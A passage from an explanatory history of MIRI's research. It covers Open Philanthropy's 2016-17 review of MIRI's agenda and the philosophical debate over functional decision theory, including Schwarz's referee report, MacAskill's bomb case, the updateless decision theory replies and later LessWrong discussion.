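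Soares accepted that the missing examples were a weakness. The slowness bothered him less, because the best existing accounts of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so even an extremely slow algorithm is an improvement. He also argued that the reviewers had seen work on two halves of one problem. One paper handled logical relations between statements, and the other handled patterns in which statements are true. The obvious ways of doing each didn't work together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. That's a fair point, but the reviewers could hardly have known it, since MIRI was keeping that result confidential.

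### Whether the work mattered

The advisers mainly questioned the work's relevance. Several expected advanced AI to reason by rules of thumb and evidence, with little use of proofs, so they didn't expect Löb's theorem to cause it much trouble. One suggested that even a proof-based agent could get around the obstacle by adding a fixed number of axioms, each stating that the system below it can be trusted. Soares answered that MIRI knew about this but saw the obstacle as a symptom of nobody having a good account of how any reasoner should think about itself, which patching one case wouldn't provide. He added that rules of thumb have to approximate something, and if that doesn't work, the approximation probably won't either.

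Another adviser held up a different kind of research, the work on double Q-learning, as a model. Q-learning, a common way of training AI systems by reward, makes them overestimate how good their situation is, and double Q-learning is a modified version that corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected other people to do it anyway. He traced the disagreement to two questions that reviews of individual papers couldn't have settled. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a smarter-than-human AI safe if nobody understands how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI gets built first.

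Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. They compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervisor would have made a substantial difference.

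Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the work better. His opinion was the best informed, but it was also the least independent because he had helped create the work.

MIRI got $500,000, a third of what the larger grant would have paid in its first year. Open Philanthropy's reasons included uncertainty about its own verdict and MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem. In October 2017 it renewed and increased its support, with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

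### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should pick the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everyone else who runs or accurately predicts the same function.

They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure the other will too. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on the same sum. Similarly, Newcomb's predictor and the agent both depend on the agent's decision function, so the agent takes one box.

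The theory is also supposed to improve on evidential decision theory, and the usual test is the smoking lesion. In this story smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because a lesion doesn't run or predict anyone's decision function.

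In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke, because the two cases have the same structure. Yudkowsky replied that, by causal decision theory's own standards, even a causal agent treats the two cases differently if asked early enough. It will gladly sign a binding promise to take one box if offered one before the predictor makes its prediction. But it will refuse to sign a binding promise not to smoke, even before any cancer develops, because the promise won't improve its health.

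The standard defence of taking both boxes is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could invent a predictor who rewards people for their method of deciding, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you do, and anyone can take one box. They call problems like Newcomb's "fair" and claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems.

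### The referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal and explained its rejection in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but they had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, poorly situated in the literature and lacking coherent arguments for its main claims. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders. Top philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision.

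Schwarz's most basic disagreement with functional decision theory was about what counts as doing well. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know nothing like this will ever happen again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz found this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and refusing won't change that. He admitted that neither side could prove its case from premises the other accepts.

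He then gave an example where he thought functional agents do worse on any measure. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. A functional agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in the same position stays childless and happy.

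The technical objections are more damaging because they don't depend on intuitions about cases. To evaluate an option, a functional agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give. Mathematicians often make false suppositions, but they do so to derive a contradiction. From "there is a largest prime" you can derive anything. If the agent's function really does choose one box, then supposing that it chooses both also lets you derive anything, including that the opaque box contains a million dollars.

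LessWrong contributors had run into this problem years earlier, with the agent that took $5 because it could prove that taking $10 would get it nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares listed the problem as an open question in their theory, but Schwarz saw it as a reason to doubt that they had a theory yet. He also doubted their claim that they could adapt a well-known theorem by James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from simpler rules about preference. The theorem needs probabilities that stay consistent under a supposition, and an impossible supposition makes them inconsistent.

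Schwarz suggested supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". He also named earlier work by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier that the submitted paper should have discussed. The public preprint lists a 1994 work by Gauthier among its forerunners, but not the book Schwarz had in mind. Schwarz offered another explanation for why refusing blackmail seems attractive. A causal agent will refuse if you give it a vengeful streak, so that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay.

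In January 2019 a commenter replied that the cases in which functional agents lose are impossible if the predictions are perfect, since a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never approach someone who would refuse, and rare if the predictions are only very good. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors all along. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but didn't think this was the right test. A LessWrong user, dxu, argued that people being blackmailed can't be sure they are real, since they might be hypothetical people the blackmailer is imagining, but Schwarz said he was quite sure he was real.

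### A bomb in the left-hand box

In September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which contains the case that people now argue about most. In it, you must choose between two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if it expected you to take the right one. It left a note saying that it had expected this. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

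Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. Before the prediction, a policy of going left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while going right almost certainly costs $100. Going left is therefore better in advance unless you would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death. But you can read the note, so you know exactly what each choice will bring, and MacAskill thought that under any decent theory you should then choose the best outcome.

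He also argued that the theory fails on the kind of problem it was designed to solve. A predictor could do better than chance without running anything like your decision function, for example by noticing that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. A functional agent should then treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski, who had seen a draft, suggested accepting this. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

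Another of MacAskill's arguments concerns when two things are running the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever yours shows none, and none wherever yours shows one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function, written differently, if it means the opposite. MacAskill thought no further fact settles which interpretation is right. But if whether the predictor ran your function is a matter of interpretation, then so is whether you should take one box.

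MacAskill proposed keeping causal decision theory and applying it to characters as well as acts. On this view, defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

Demski replied that functional decision theory was vague partly by design, because it was an umbrella term, and that people should look at updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT has a clear standard, which is that the best policy is the one with the highest expected value according to the probabilities you started with. In the bomb case, those probabilities make it nearly certain that someone who goes left finds no bomb. Demski also thought that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how an agent comes to face it. The note makes sense only as part of a longer story in which people who go left do very well.

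Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take the left box and save $100. If you then find a real bomb there, the predictor has made its one mistake, and even under UDT you should take the right box. The objection works only if the simulation sees a bomb too.

Demski answered the complaint that the theory has no clear standard of success, although he conceded that UDT as he described it leaves out multiplayer games and logical uncertainty. His defence doesn't explain why the starting probabilities should still matter to someone standing in front of the bomb. The argument over counterfactual mugging had reached the same disagreement ten years earlier.

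### The debate since then

People were still making both arguments in 2026. That June, in the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in the theory. A commenter objected that you can invent such a government for any theory, so the case is unfair. But a causal theorist thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the result depends on what is already in the box. As Schwarz had complained in his report, nobody had a definition of "fair" that didn't favour one side.

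Early that July, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposed a compromise. Nearly everyone agrees that you would do well to bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail. The post suggests committing now, once, to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. You would then act just as a functional agent does, and nobody would have to call it rational to burn to death. The post also rewrites MacAskill's case so that the prediction is explicitly about what you do on seeing a bomb, which removes the ambiguity. It objects to his alternative, which judges characters by their consequences. In counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, heads was never possible, so an agent that follows his approach has no reason to be the kind that pays.

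A practical advantage of the truce is that philosophers have already written about binding yourself. The post's author names Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" as the most similar academic theory, because under it you act as you would have bound yourself to act, but admits to not having read any of the academic papers in full. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited Meacham in 2017, so in this case at least, LessWrong writers had found their predecessor.

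Academics have been more receptive to the work on cooperating programs. A computer scientist can check or use Critch's theorem without taking a position on Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld's 2022 note compared FairBot with other programs that achieve cooperation, and by 2026 *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* had brought the subject to the machine-learning conference ICML.
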